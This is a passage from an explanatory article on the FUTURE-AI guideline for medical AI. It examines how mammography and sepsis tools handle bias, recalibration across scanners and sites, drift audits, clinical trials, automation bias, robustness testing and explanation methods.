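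The British study also left out women who had no later screening result to confirm that they were healthy. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed some of the women whom the service reaches least. Their study is still unusual in its attention to ethnicity. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that none of its included studies had reported performance by ethnicity as a subgroup chosen in advance.

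### What it costs to correct a bias

Lekadir and colleagues suggest several corrections. One is resampling, which changes how often each group's cases appear in training. Another is equalised odds post-processing, which leaves the model unchanged but adjusts its decisions for each group until the error rates match. Corrections can lower accuracy. In one case from the guideline's table of examples, resampling removed a sex bias but made the model perform worse.

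The Emory figures show the problem with adjusting decisions. To close the six-point gap in sensitivity, a hospital could lower the threshold for Black women. This would find more of their cancers but also cause more false alarms, so the false positive rates would no longer match. Or it could raise the threshold for White women until their sensitivity fell to 71%, which would miss about 37 more of their 619 cancers without benefiting any Black women.

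Improving the model for the group on which it performs worst avoids this trade-off, but usually requires more data from that group. Lekadir and colleagues recommend that developers measure how each correction affects both accuracy and fairness, and tell users about any bias that remains. They do not say how much accuracy developers should give up for a gain in fairness.

### Why one accuracy figure does not travel

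Prevalence can differ between hospitals just as it can between groups of patients. A tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of 69% at a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, but only about 16% where 2% do. The theorem applies here too, so an imperfect tool with equal error rates at both hospitals could not also have the same positive predictive value at both.

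The Lunit tool is a real example. In the study behind its US Food and Drug Administration clearance, it had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 84%. Brown-Mulry and colleagues calculate its predictive value in that study as 84%. Those figures imply that about half of the cases had cancer. At Emory, where fewer than 1% of examinations found cancer, the predictive value was 8%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.91.

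For Universality 1, developers list where they expect people to use the tool and what might differ between those places. The FUTURE-AI guideline mentions users, clinical definitions, medical equipment and computer systems, but not prevalence, which would be one of the most useful items on the list.

Universality 2 is about shared standards, such as DICOM for image files, SNOMED CT for clinical terms and BI-RADS for mammogram findings. Shared definitions of the outcome matter just as much. When Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months of screening, Google's tool had a sensitivity of 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. When they counted only cancers detected at screening, the tool's sensitivity rose to 91%. Both figures are correct, but a hospital comparing sensitivities from vendors that used different definitions could easily buy the worse tool.

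### External validation and local validity

For Universality 3, developers test the tool on external data and, unless they intend it for a single centre, run clinical studies at several sites. These tests can reveal a steep drop in performance. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a benchmark of five types of model across four countries, the AUROC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when models moved to a new population. A drop from 0.9 to 0.65, for example, would leave a good tool about as weak as the first sepsis model.

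A tool can pass external validation and still need a new threshold at each site, as the second sepsis model did. After their study of past records, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's tool at 12 sites across two London screening services without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds on older data from the same services. The tool ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, but it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the tool flagged 6.7% and 10% over the following weeks.

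New equipment was one likely cause. In the older records, the tool had flagged 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those from an older one. The *Ten Years* review describes a more extreme case from a regional UK programme, where the tool flagged 48.3% of women at the vendor's threshold. Local calibration cut this to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate.

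*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of equipment directly by running a commercial tool on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. With the same threshold for all three, the tool caught about 90% of the cancers on Siemens and GE images but only 23 of the 35 on Philips images. Separate thresholds raised the Philips figure to 27 of 35 and cut the share of all women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%.

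The two radiologists who originally read the Philips images caught 33 of the 35 cancers, so the tool was still much worse than they were. Blum and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to stop using it on certain machines. The benefit of separate thresholds may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women.

A hospital cannot simply reuse another site's correction either. In the Swiss study, the best threshold was lower for Philips images than for GE images. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, found the reverse for three AI systems in Sweden. A threshold set on Philips images was too high for GE images, so the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. When they applied a threshold set on GE images to Philips images, false positives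 rose by 63% to 442%.

### Recalibration at a new site

Under Universality 4, a tool that performs worse at a new site should be recalibrated. Recalibration can mean several things, the simplest of which is moving the threshold, as Kelly and colleagues did. This changes how many people the tool flags but not their scores.

A site can also correct the probabilities. If the disease looks the same everywhere and only its prevalence differs, a simple formula works:

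new odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] ÷ [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

Suppose a tool was built at a site where 20% of patients had the disease, and it gives a patient a 50% chance of having it, which is odds of 1 to 1. At a site where 2% of patients have the disease, the formula turns this into odds of about 0.08 to 1, or a probability of about 7.5%. If the sites also differ in other ways, such as in their scanners, the new site has to compare the tool's probabilities with its own patients' outcomes and fit a correction.

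Neither method changes how the tool ranks patients at that site, so neither can improve its AUROC. A model that has lost 0.2 or 0.3 of AUROC in the move needs fine-tuning, in which developers continue its training on local data. Lekadir and colleagues give fine-tuning as an example of recalibration, but fine-tuning alters the model itself, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

All of this requires local data. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, part of the same research programme as the Google study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to set the threshold, and said it would do the same before clinical use at any centre in the NHS programme. A centre that screens 5,000 women a year would need two years of records, and a change of machine could then make those records outdated.

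### The objection that no model is universal

These results raise an objection to having a principle of universality at all. If a tool needs a different threshold for each make of scanner, and sometimes for each version of the scanner's software, no model is universal, and developers who aim for universality may end up with a tool that is mediocre everywhere. A hospital might do better with a model built on data from its own patients.

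The universality principle is more modest than its name, since Lekadir and colleagues say that a tool should transfer as widely as its "intended radius of application" requires, which for some tools is a single centre. Universality 4 is in effect their answer to the objection, because it would be unnecessary if they expected a model to work everywhere unchanged. Building a separate model for every hospital would also be impractical for breast screening, because few hospitals see enough cancers to train one. Setting a threshold takes far less data.

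A harder problem is that the law may not allow the local adaptation the guideline recommends. Lekadir and colleagues write that current regulations prevent changes to a tool after its release, because a change would formally invalidate the manufacturer's original validation. A hospital that fine-tuned a tool for its own patients could therefore invalidate the tool's approval. Lekadir and colleagues propose that future regulations permit local adaptation within acceptance criteria set in advance. Kelly and colleagues likewise call for regulatory frameworks that include "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer specifies beforehand which changes it may make.

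## Traceability and usability in the 2025 guideline

A hospital that sets its own threshold for a mammogram tool needs to know later whether that threshold still works. This falls under Traceability, which in the FUTURE-AI guideline means documenting and monitoring a tool over its whole life, from development to everyday use. (In measurement science the same word means a documented link from a result to a reference standard.)

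A hospital that screened 5,000 women a year with the tool and followed all six Traceability recommendations would hold roughly these records after the first year. Lekadir and colleagues give examples rather than templates, so some details are inferences.

| | Record | Contents after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability 1: manage risks | Risk file | Each risk with its likelihood, consequences and countermeasures, reviewed every six months |
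| Traceability 2: document the tool | Leaflet for patients and staff; technical document from the manufacturer | Intended use, known biases, training data, test results, updates |
| Traceability 3: control quality | Reports on inputs and outputs | Rejected images, implausible scores, stated confidence compared with outcomes |
| Traceability 4: audit and update | Audit report | Performance on the hospital's own recent patients, signs of drift, changes made |
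| Traceability 5: log usage | Log | An entry for each of the 5,000 examinations |
| Traceability 6: set up governance | List of responsibilities | Who maintains, supervises and audits the tool, and who answers for errors |

One entry in the risk file might concern women with breast implants, if the developers did not design the tool for them. The team would estimate how likely someone is to use the tool on these women and how much harm a wrong score could do. It would then choose a countermeasure, such as an on-screen warning or a rule that radiologists read these images without the tool. Other entries might cover untrained staff and faulty hardware.

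Lekadir and colleagues suggest recording the time, the user, an anonymised patient identifier, the action and the result in the log. If the identifier were truly anonymous, the log would be much less useful, because the hospital could never find out whether a particular woman turned out to have cancer. A code whose key the hospital stores separately would protect her identity and still let the hospital link the entry to her diagnosis. The suggested entries also leave out the software version and the threshold in force. Without these, an auditor could not tell whether a change in results came from the patients or from the tool.

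### Whether the tool's confidence is justified

Traceability 3 calls for automatic checks of the tool's inputs and outputs for problems such as missing values, wrong units, poor images and implausible results. It also calls for calibrated uncertainty estimates, such as the probability that an answer is right, so that users know how far to rely on each result.

To check this, the hospital groups past cases by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share of answers that were right. Suppose the tool gave 200 cases a confidence of 80% and was right in 140 of them, or 70%. It gave another 300 cases a confidence of 60% and was right in 180, which is exactly 60%. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

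(200/500) × |0.70 − 0.80| + (300/500) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.04

Even an error of 0.04 can matter, because all of it comes from the answers in which the tool was more confident. It got 60 of those wrong, when its stated confidence implied 40. A busy radiologist is more likely to accept those answers without checking them.

A low calibration error also doesn't make a tool useful. This one was right in 320 of the 500 cases (64%). If it had stated 64% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but the stated confidence wouldn't have helped anyone tell which answers were more likely to be right.

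Calibration is also harder to judge in screening because almost everyone is healthy. A tool that called every woman healthy with 99% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated but would find no cancers. The hospital should therefore check calibration separately among the women the tool flags. The guideline does not specify a calibration measure or an acceptable level of error.

### How a hospital can detect drift

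A tool that worked well when the hospital installed it can get worse without anyone changing it. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example when a new mammography machine produces different images. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, warn that a model predicting mortality accurately today could be obsolete in five years as treatment guidelines evolve.

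Individual clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's calibration across a population, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. This helps explain how hundreds of hospitals could use the first Epic sepsis model without recognising how poorly it worked.

Data drift is the easier kind to detect because the hospital does not need to know who has cancer. It can compare recent images or scores with those from a reference period. At 5,000 examinations a year, a tool that flags 10% of women flags about 42 a month. If only chance affected the count, it would fall between 23 and 60 in nearly every month. If a software upgrade tripled the rate, as happened in one British programme, the tool would flag about 125 women in the first month.

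A steady flag rate does not prove that the tool still works, since it could be flagging the same number of women but the wrong ones. The hospital needs outcomes to check this, and it has few of them. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would see about 40 a year. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss about 8 of them instead of 4. But a tool still at 90% would miss 8 or more in about one year in 25, and a tool that had fallen to 80% would miss fewer than 8 in more than two years out of five. Hospitals that use the same version of the tool with the same machines would learn much more by pooling their results. They would still have to wait, because some missed cancers are found only between screening rounds, up to two years later.

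Under Traceability 4, an audit schedule should specify:

- the dates, for example once or twice a year
- the data, such as new cases from the local hospital
- the criteria, such as accuracy, consistency, fairness and data security
- the auditor, who may be an internal team or an outside company
- how to detect drift
- what happens afterwards, including updates, reports to managers and clinicians, and a check on whether each update helped

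Two useful items are missing: the number of cases an audit needs, and the result at which the hospital must adjust the tool or switch it off. Without the second, a hospital could audit every year and never act. Fixed audit dates are also not enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) advises ultrasound departments to recheck a tool's measurements whenever its software version changes.

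### Changing a tool after release

An audit that finds drift should lead to an update. The guideline's claim that regulation blocks such updates was already out of date for the United States when the guideline appeared in February 2025. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans on 4 December 2024, after a draft in April 2023, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024).

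The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* explains that the testing methods include acceptance criteria set in advance, which is close to what Lekadir and colleagues had proposed. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

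Fibresolve, for example, has been updated under such a plan. It helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers had to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to confirm that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups.

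Few manufacturers had plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 (17%), including 15 in radiology. Manufacturers had only the draft guidance for most of that year, so the share may well have risen since.

These plans help manufacturers more than hospitals. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a tool on its own patients gains nothing unless the manufacturer has included local tuning in the plan. Hospitals may also receive new versions that no regulator has tested individually. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial mammogram tool on past screening records. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older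 one. For cancers that appeared between screening rounds, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update was probably an improvement, but a hospital that had organized its work around the old scores would have to test that setup again.

### Who answers for an error

Traceability 6 recommends specifying how clinicians, hospitals, developers and manufacturers share responsibility for errors, and compensating and supporting patients harmed by an error. It does not include a way to divide that responsibility. Lekadir and colleagues acknowledge that liability is "yet to be addressed", including who should perform audits and who should be accountable for errors.

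A hospital might raise the mammogram tool's threshold after buying a new machine, and the tool and the radiologist might then both miss a cancer. The hospital could be liable for changing the threshold, the manufacturer for selling a tool that needed the change, or the radiologist for agreeing with the result. The guideline does not settle who would be liable, whether skipping an audit would add to the hospital's liability, or who would pay the patient.

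In practice, responsibility tends to fall on clinicians. Elnaeem writes that no current framework transfers any of it to software, and that legal analyses place it with the operator and the supervising clinician. Sánchez writes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Sánchez also cites an opinion article from September 2026 which reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor.

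### Ease of use and clinical benefit

If clinicians must answer for a tool's errors, they need to be able to use it well. The Usability principle requires that the tool be easy for clinicians to use and that it do some good in practice without causing harm.

The first four recommendations are mainly about the users. For Usability 1, developers ask radiologists and others what they need from the tool. For Usability 2, they build an interface that lets radiologists check the tool's inputs and results and overrule it. Usability 3 covers training, in languages and formats that suit the staff. For Usability 4, developers test the tool with a varied group of users. The developers might use a satisfaction questionnaire, time each diagnosis with and without the tool, or record how long new users take to become competent.

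For Usability 5, developers assess clinical benefit by comparing the tool with current care, for example in a randomised trial, which assigns patients or clinicians by chance to the tool or to usual practice. A tool can do well on Usability 4 and badly on Usability 5. Radiologists might like a mammogram tool that cuts their reading time by a third, but if they are faster because they no longer look closely, they will miss more cancers.

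The benefit under Usability 5 can be to patients, clinicians or the organisation, so a tool that only saves money can qualify if it is safe. This is reasonable where radiologists are scarce. But a hospital that buys a tool to save money needs good evidence that patients are no worse off, and a trial usually has to be large to show this.

### What randomised trials have found

Sánchez reviews several randomised trials, including these:

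| Task | Participants | Result without AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden (MASAI) | 105,934 women | 5.0 cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 |
| Colonoscopy, first trial | 685 patients | Adenomas found in 40.4% | Adenomas found in 54.8% |
| Colonoscopy, second trial | 1,058 patients | Adenomas found in 20.3% | Adenomas found in 29.1% |
| Diagnosis from written cases with GPT-4 | 50 physicians | Median score of 74% | Median score of 76% |

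In the MASAI trial, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk scores. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower in the group that used the software.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is whether fewer women are diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the trial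 met its target, but it did not establish a reduction. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

This is strong evidence for Usability 5, since the tool saved a lot of work without any apparent loss of safety. But the evidence leaves out the outcomes that matter most to patients. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of women treated unnecessarily. The two colonoscopy trials did not measure bowel cancer or deaths either. Adenomas are growths that can become cancerous, and in the first trial most of the extra ones were small.

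In the GPT-4 trial, the model alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the physicians had access to advice much better than their own judgement, yet they gained almost nothing from it. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, but that will not help much if doctors still ignore the models' best advice.

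Sánchez suggests the task may explain the difference. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, while checking a suggested diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it directly.

### Trusting bad advice

People can also accept advice they should reject. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), published in *NEJM AI*, reports a study of the general public. The researchers took 150 medical questions that doctors had answered on an online health service and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and the researchers then sorted those answers into high and low accuracy.

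About 300 people took part in three experiments, which the preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), describes in detail. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they rated answers without knowing the source:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
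|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Other physicians rated all the answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors', so participants were not necessarily wrong to trust the two equally. But participants also trusted the low-accuracy answers almost as much as the high-accuracy ones, which is worrying.

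The study has limits. GPT-3 is an old model, participants only imagined being patients, and an answer counted as low accuracy even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". Newer models make fewer mistakes, but nothing in the study suggests that people would be better at spotting those that remain.

### Whether human oversight works

Lekadir and colleagues call human oversight "essential" and rely on clinicians to catch a tool's errors. Clinicians may miss those errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

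Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. Experience is therefore only a partial protection. The figures can't be used to estimate how often radiologists would be misled in practice, because real tools are wrong much less often and no patient was at risk in the experiment.

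A tool can also mislead its users by failing to flag something. In a second experiment in Sánchez's review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without it but only 39% with it.

How much this matters depends on how good the tool is. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the radiologist accepts every correct flag and finds either 71% or 39% of the cancers the tool misses. The weaker tool finds 66 of the 100 cancers, about the same share as the Swiss tool found on Philips images.

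| | Found by the tool | Total with an alert radiologist | Total with an over-reliant radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool | 90 | 97 | 94 |
| Weaker tool | 66 | 90 | 79 |

Over-reliance causes three missed cancers with the good tool and eleven with the weaker one. The result for the good tool is consistent with screening improving overall in MASAI. Oversight therefore fails most often when a tool has drifted or does not suit the local machines, which is when the hospital most needs it, so having a radiologist check the tool's output does not replace the audits in Traceability 4.

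Training does not fully solve the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Explanations of the tool's output do not reliably help either and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

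A hospital could instead have radiologists record their own judgement before they see the tool's, although this would use some of the time the tool saves. Sánchez also proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with a tool. A low rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. To find out which, the hospital would have to count how many of the tool's errors the radiologists corrected, which it can do only if its log links to later outcomes.

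Oversight also depends on clinicians keeping skills they may now use less. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Sánchez suggests that hospitals regularly test how well clinicians perform without AI, but nobody has yet shown that such tests make patients safer.

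## Robustness, explainability and the general recommendations

A hospital can learn from its audits that a tool stopped working after a change of machine or software. Developers can find many such weaknesses before release by testing for robustness, which Lekadir and colleagues define as the ability to maintain performance when the input data vary in expected or unexpected ways.

Robustness overlaps with universality, but it concerns the data rather than places and people. A tool can lack robustness within a single hospital, for example if it fails whenever a woman moves during the X-ray. It can also lack universality even with perfect images, for example if it does worse at a new hospital because doctors there define the disease differently. A new hospital with a new make of scanner raises both problems, and Lekadir and colleagues list domain adaptation, explained below, as a remedy for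 each.

External validation changes the patients, scanners and staff at once, so if the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 at a hospital abroad, nobody can tell which change caused it. A robustness test can change one thing at a time, which makes the cause easier to find.

### An inventory of variations

For Robustness 1, developers list what might vary in the tool's input. Lekadir and colleagues suggest looking at equipment, scanning protocols, operators, image faults and context. For example, operators differ in skill and get tired, patients move, sensors fail, and busy emergency units may produce poorer images.

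The list for a mammogram tool would be long. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 machines in the United Kingdom. There were only seven models, but each had two to seven versions of its control software and three to ten image processing versions or settings. The five centres with Fujifilm machines all processed their images differently. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard X-ray dose, and only about a third used the standard dose.

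AI companies mostly train their tools on processed images because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed ones for long, so a change in processing can affect how the tools perform. Manufacturers design the processing for human eyes. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a case in which an upgrade changed the sharpness of images so slightly that people could hardly see it, but an AI tool then recalled about four times as many women.

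The audit did not run an AI tool on the images, so it shows how much the machines vary but not which differences affect a tool's performance. Developers may also struggle to compile such a list, because each manufacturer stores the processing settings in a different part of the image file.

### Training data that cover the variations

For Robustness 2, developers collect training data that reflect these variations, including rare cases and imperfect scans, and can add artificial examples. Even carefully collected data will be somewhat out of date. For example, a mammogram is ideally labelled normal only after the woman's next screening visit, so the images are a few years old when training begins, and hospitals will have upgraded some of their machines since.

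The Swiss study by Blum and colleagues, in which a commercial tool missed many cancers on Philips images, shows what a gap in the training data may do. An executive of iCAD, which makes the tool, told the researchers that the company had trained it on about 6 million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The tool scores each mammogram from 0 to 100:

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
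| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Share flagged at a common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Best threshold for this machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |

A radiologist who had learned on a Siemens machine that cancers usually score about 75 might dismiss a score of 28 on a Philips machine, even though 28 is typical of cancers on that machine. Blum and colleagues warn radiologists about this kind of misreading.

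Each machine imaged different women, so differences between patients could explain some of the gap. But after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors, the average score on Philips images was still about 10 points lower. The training data are a likely cause, though iCAD has not published the details needed to confirm it.

The three systems that Schurz and colleagues tested in Sweden performed significantly better on Philips images than on GE images, so Philips images are not generally harder for AI to read. The weakness lies in a particular combination of tool and machine, and a hospital cannot infer it from tests of another company's tool.

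### Robustness tests and remedies

For Robustness 3, developers test the tool under realistic variations. One method is a test-retest study, in which staff scan the same patients twice, close enough together that the disease has not changed, and developers compare the tool's two results. This is a looser test than measurement science's definition of repeatability requires. Suppose they scan 200 women twice and the average score is 4% both times, but six women move above the 5% threshold on the second scan and six others move below it. The decision for these 12 women, or 6%, depended on which image the tool received, and comparing the averages would not show this.

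If the second scan is on a different machine, the comparison measures the effect of the equipment on images of the same patient. But every extra mammogram exposes a woman to radiation. Imaging a phantom, an object with breast-like structures inside, avoids this. Mackenzie and colleagues took their settings from phantom images, but caution that a machine may process a phantom differently from breast tissue.

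Developers can also simulate variation by adding noise or blur to existing images in small steps. Suppose a tool's sensitivity is 90% on the original images, 89% with slight blur and 70% with strong blur. The hospital could then set its automatic quality check to reject images with strong blur. A similar test of sharpness might have predicted the fourfold jump in recalls. Simulations take little effort, but they cover only the changes someone thought to include.

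A tool may also do well on one robustness measure and badly on another. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025) recommends weighing such trade-offs according to the risk of the application and the people it affects. Its example is a language model whose summaries might influence a doctor's decisions by emphasising certain conditions. Testing the summary alone would not reveal that effect, so the test has to include the doctor.

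If a tool fails, developers have several remedies:

- Data augmentation: they train the model on altered copies of images, such as blurred or brighter ones, with the same correct answers.
- Data harmonisation: they adjust data from different machines to make them comparable, for example by giving all images the same average brightness and contrast.
- Domain adaptation: they adapt the model to a new machine, for example by training it to rely on features that look similar on the old and new machines.

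These remedies can also remove useful information. If one hospital has both a different scanner and sicker patients, harmonisation may erase some of the differences caused by disease. A model trained to ignore blur may also miss fine details that could indicate an early cancer. Lekadir and colleagues therefore recommend testing the remedies as well as the original model.

### When a tool needs explanations

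Under the Explainability principle, a tool should provide clinically meaningful information about the logic behind its decisions. But the first step in Explainability 1 is to establish with users and experts whether the tool needs explanations. Lekadir and colleagues consider them unnecessary for software that outlines structures on a scan but critical for diagnosis. This makes sense because a doctor can check an outline by looking at the scan, which is often not enough to check a diagnosis.

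If the tool needs explanations, the team decides what they are for and which method to use. An explanation can describe the model's overall behaviour or a single decision. The team should also anticipate problems, such as users relying too heavily on the tool.

Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (2025), take a similar view, based on a 2022 workshop with 14 academic experts. They write that clinicians do not necessarily need explanations in daily use, but that explanations become useful when a clinician disagrees with the tool. It matters more that clinicians know what data the developers used, how accurate the tool is, where it is biased and how uncertain its result is. Patients may care more about their doctor's judgement than about an explanation of the software. Lekadir and several other members of the FUTURE-AI consortium co-wrote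 the paper, so it is not independent support for the guideline.

Explainability 2, on evaluating explanations, has only the lower rating, even for deployable tools. Explainability is the only principle whose main evaluation step has the lower rating for these tools. The rating is hard to defend when a team has decided that explanations are critical, because a wrong explanation could then mislead a doctor. Lekadir and colleagues do not explain the rating. One possible reason is that researchers lack standard measures for evaluating explanations, which makes studies hard to compare, as *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) points out.

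### Heatmaps, feature attribution and counterfactuals

Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For complex models, developers use post hoc methods, which produce an explanation after training without changing the model.

For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most affected the result. One common method is Grad-CAM. An image-reading network contains a stack of coarse internal maps, each of which responds to a certain pattern in the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the cancer score would rise if each map were slightly stronger, and uses these amounts as weights:

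heatmap = the positive part of (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here each A is a map and each w is its weight. The program then lays the heatmap over the mammogram.

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs. SHAP is a widely used method based on game theory. Suppose a model gives a typical patient a 10% risk of sepsis. A fast heart rate alone raises this to 16%, low blood pressure alone raises it to 20%, and the two together raise it to 40%. The heart rate adds 6 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 13 points. Blood pressure adds 10 or 24, an average of 17. Together they account for the full 30-point increase. Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to one patient's data and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

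A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the result. If the alert threshold in the sepsis example is 25%, normal blood pressure would have prevented the alert, because the patient's predicted risk would have been 16%. Doctors may find this easier to understand than a list of contributions. But both methods describe the model and not the patient's body, so giving the patient a drug to raise blood pressure would not necessarily reduce the risk of sepsis.

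Researchers disagree about whether doctors should prefer simple models. Goisauf and colleagues note that designing a model to be simple from the start can make it less accurate. Pulakkat Warrier, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncloaking the black-box*, a review about infectious diseases, argue that interpretable models can sometimes compete with complex ones. Their example is a sepsis model that matched neural networks. But that model used gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, with SHAP to explain the results. The same review classes a popular form of gradient boosting as a black box, so the example shows only that developers can add explanations to a complex model without losing accuracy.

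### How to test an explanation

Lekadir and colleagues recommend testing explanations first by computer and then with users. They name several properties to measure but do not define the tests. For a mammogram tool, the tests could be:

- Fidelity: hide the highlighted area and see whether the cancer score falls more than when you hide another area of the same size.
- Completeness: check that the contributions add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the typical one, as 13 and 17 add up to the 30-point increase in the sepsis example.
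- Consistency: check that similar cases with similar scores get similar explanations.
- Stability: add noise too faint to change the score and check that the explanation does not change either.

An explanation can look right and still fail these tests. A heatmap centred on a tumour is convincing even if the model relied on something else. A heatmap that highlights a printed label in the corner looks absurd, but it may accurately show what a bad model relied on. Lekadir and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts judge whether explanations are clinically meaningful, but the panel could approve the misleading heatmap and reject the accurate one. It should therefore see only explanations that have already passed the fidelity test.

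### The dispute over explanations

Critics argue that post hoc explanations give doctors false confidence. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* (2026), a review of AI in eye surgery, warns that people often read too much into heatmaps, which do not establish causes. A heatmap may correctly mark a suspicious lump without showing why the model called it cancer. For imaging tools, the review puts more weight on detecting unfamiliar images and declining to give a result for them. It recommends judging explanations by their stability and whether they improve clinicians' understanding, not by how plausible they seem.

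On this view, doctors should trust a tool because studies show that it works, just as they trust a drug that has done well in trials even if nobody fully understands its mechanism. The case of the first Epic sepsis model supports this view. The model was a weighted sum, one of the easiest kinds to explain, but only an external validation exposed its weakness.

Defenders reply that explanations can reveal errors that accuracy figures don't show. A model might score well on test data from several hospitals because they all mark their scans in a way that gives away the diagnosis. A heatmap could reveal this before the tool is used at a hospital without such marks. Pulakkat Warrier and colleagues argue that explanations help find systematic biases, though not random errors in the data. In the sepsis case, a list of the most influential inputs might have led people to suspect earlier that the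 model was following doctors' actions.

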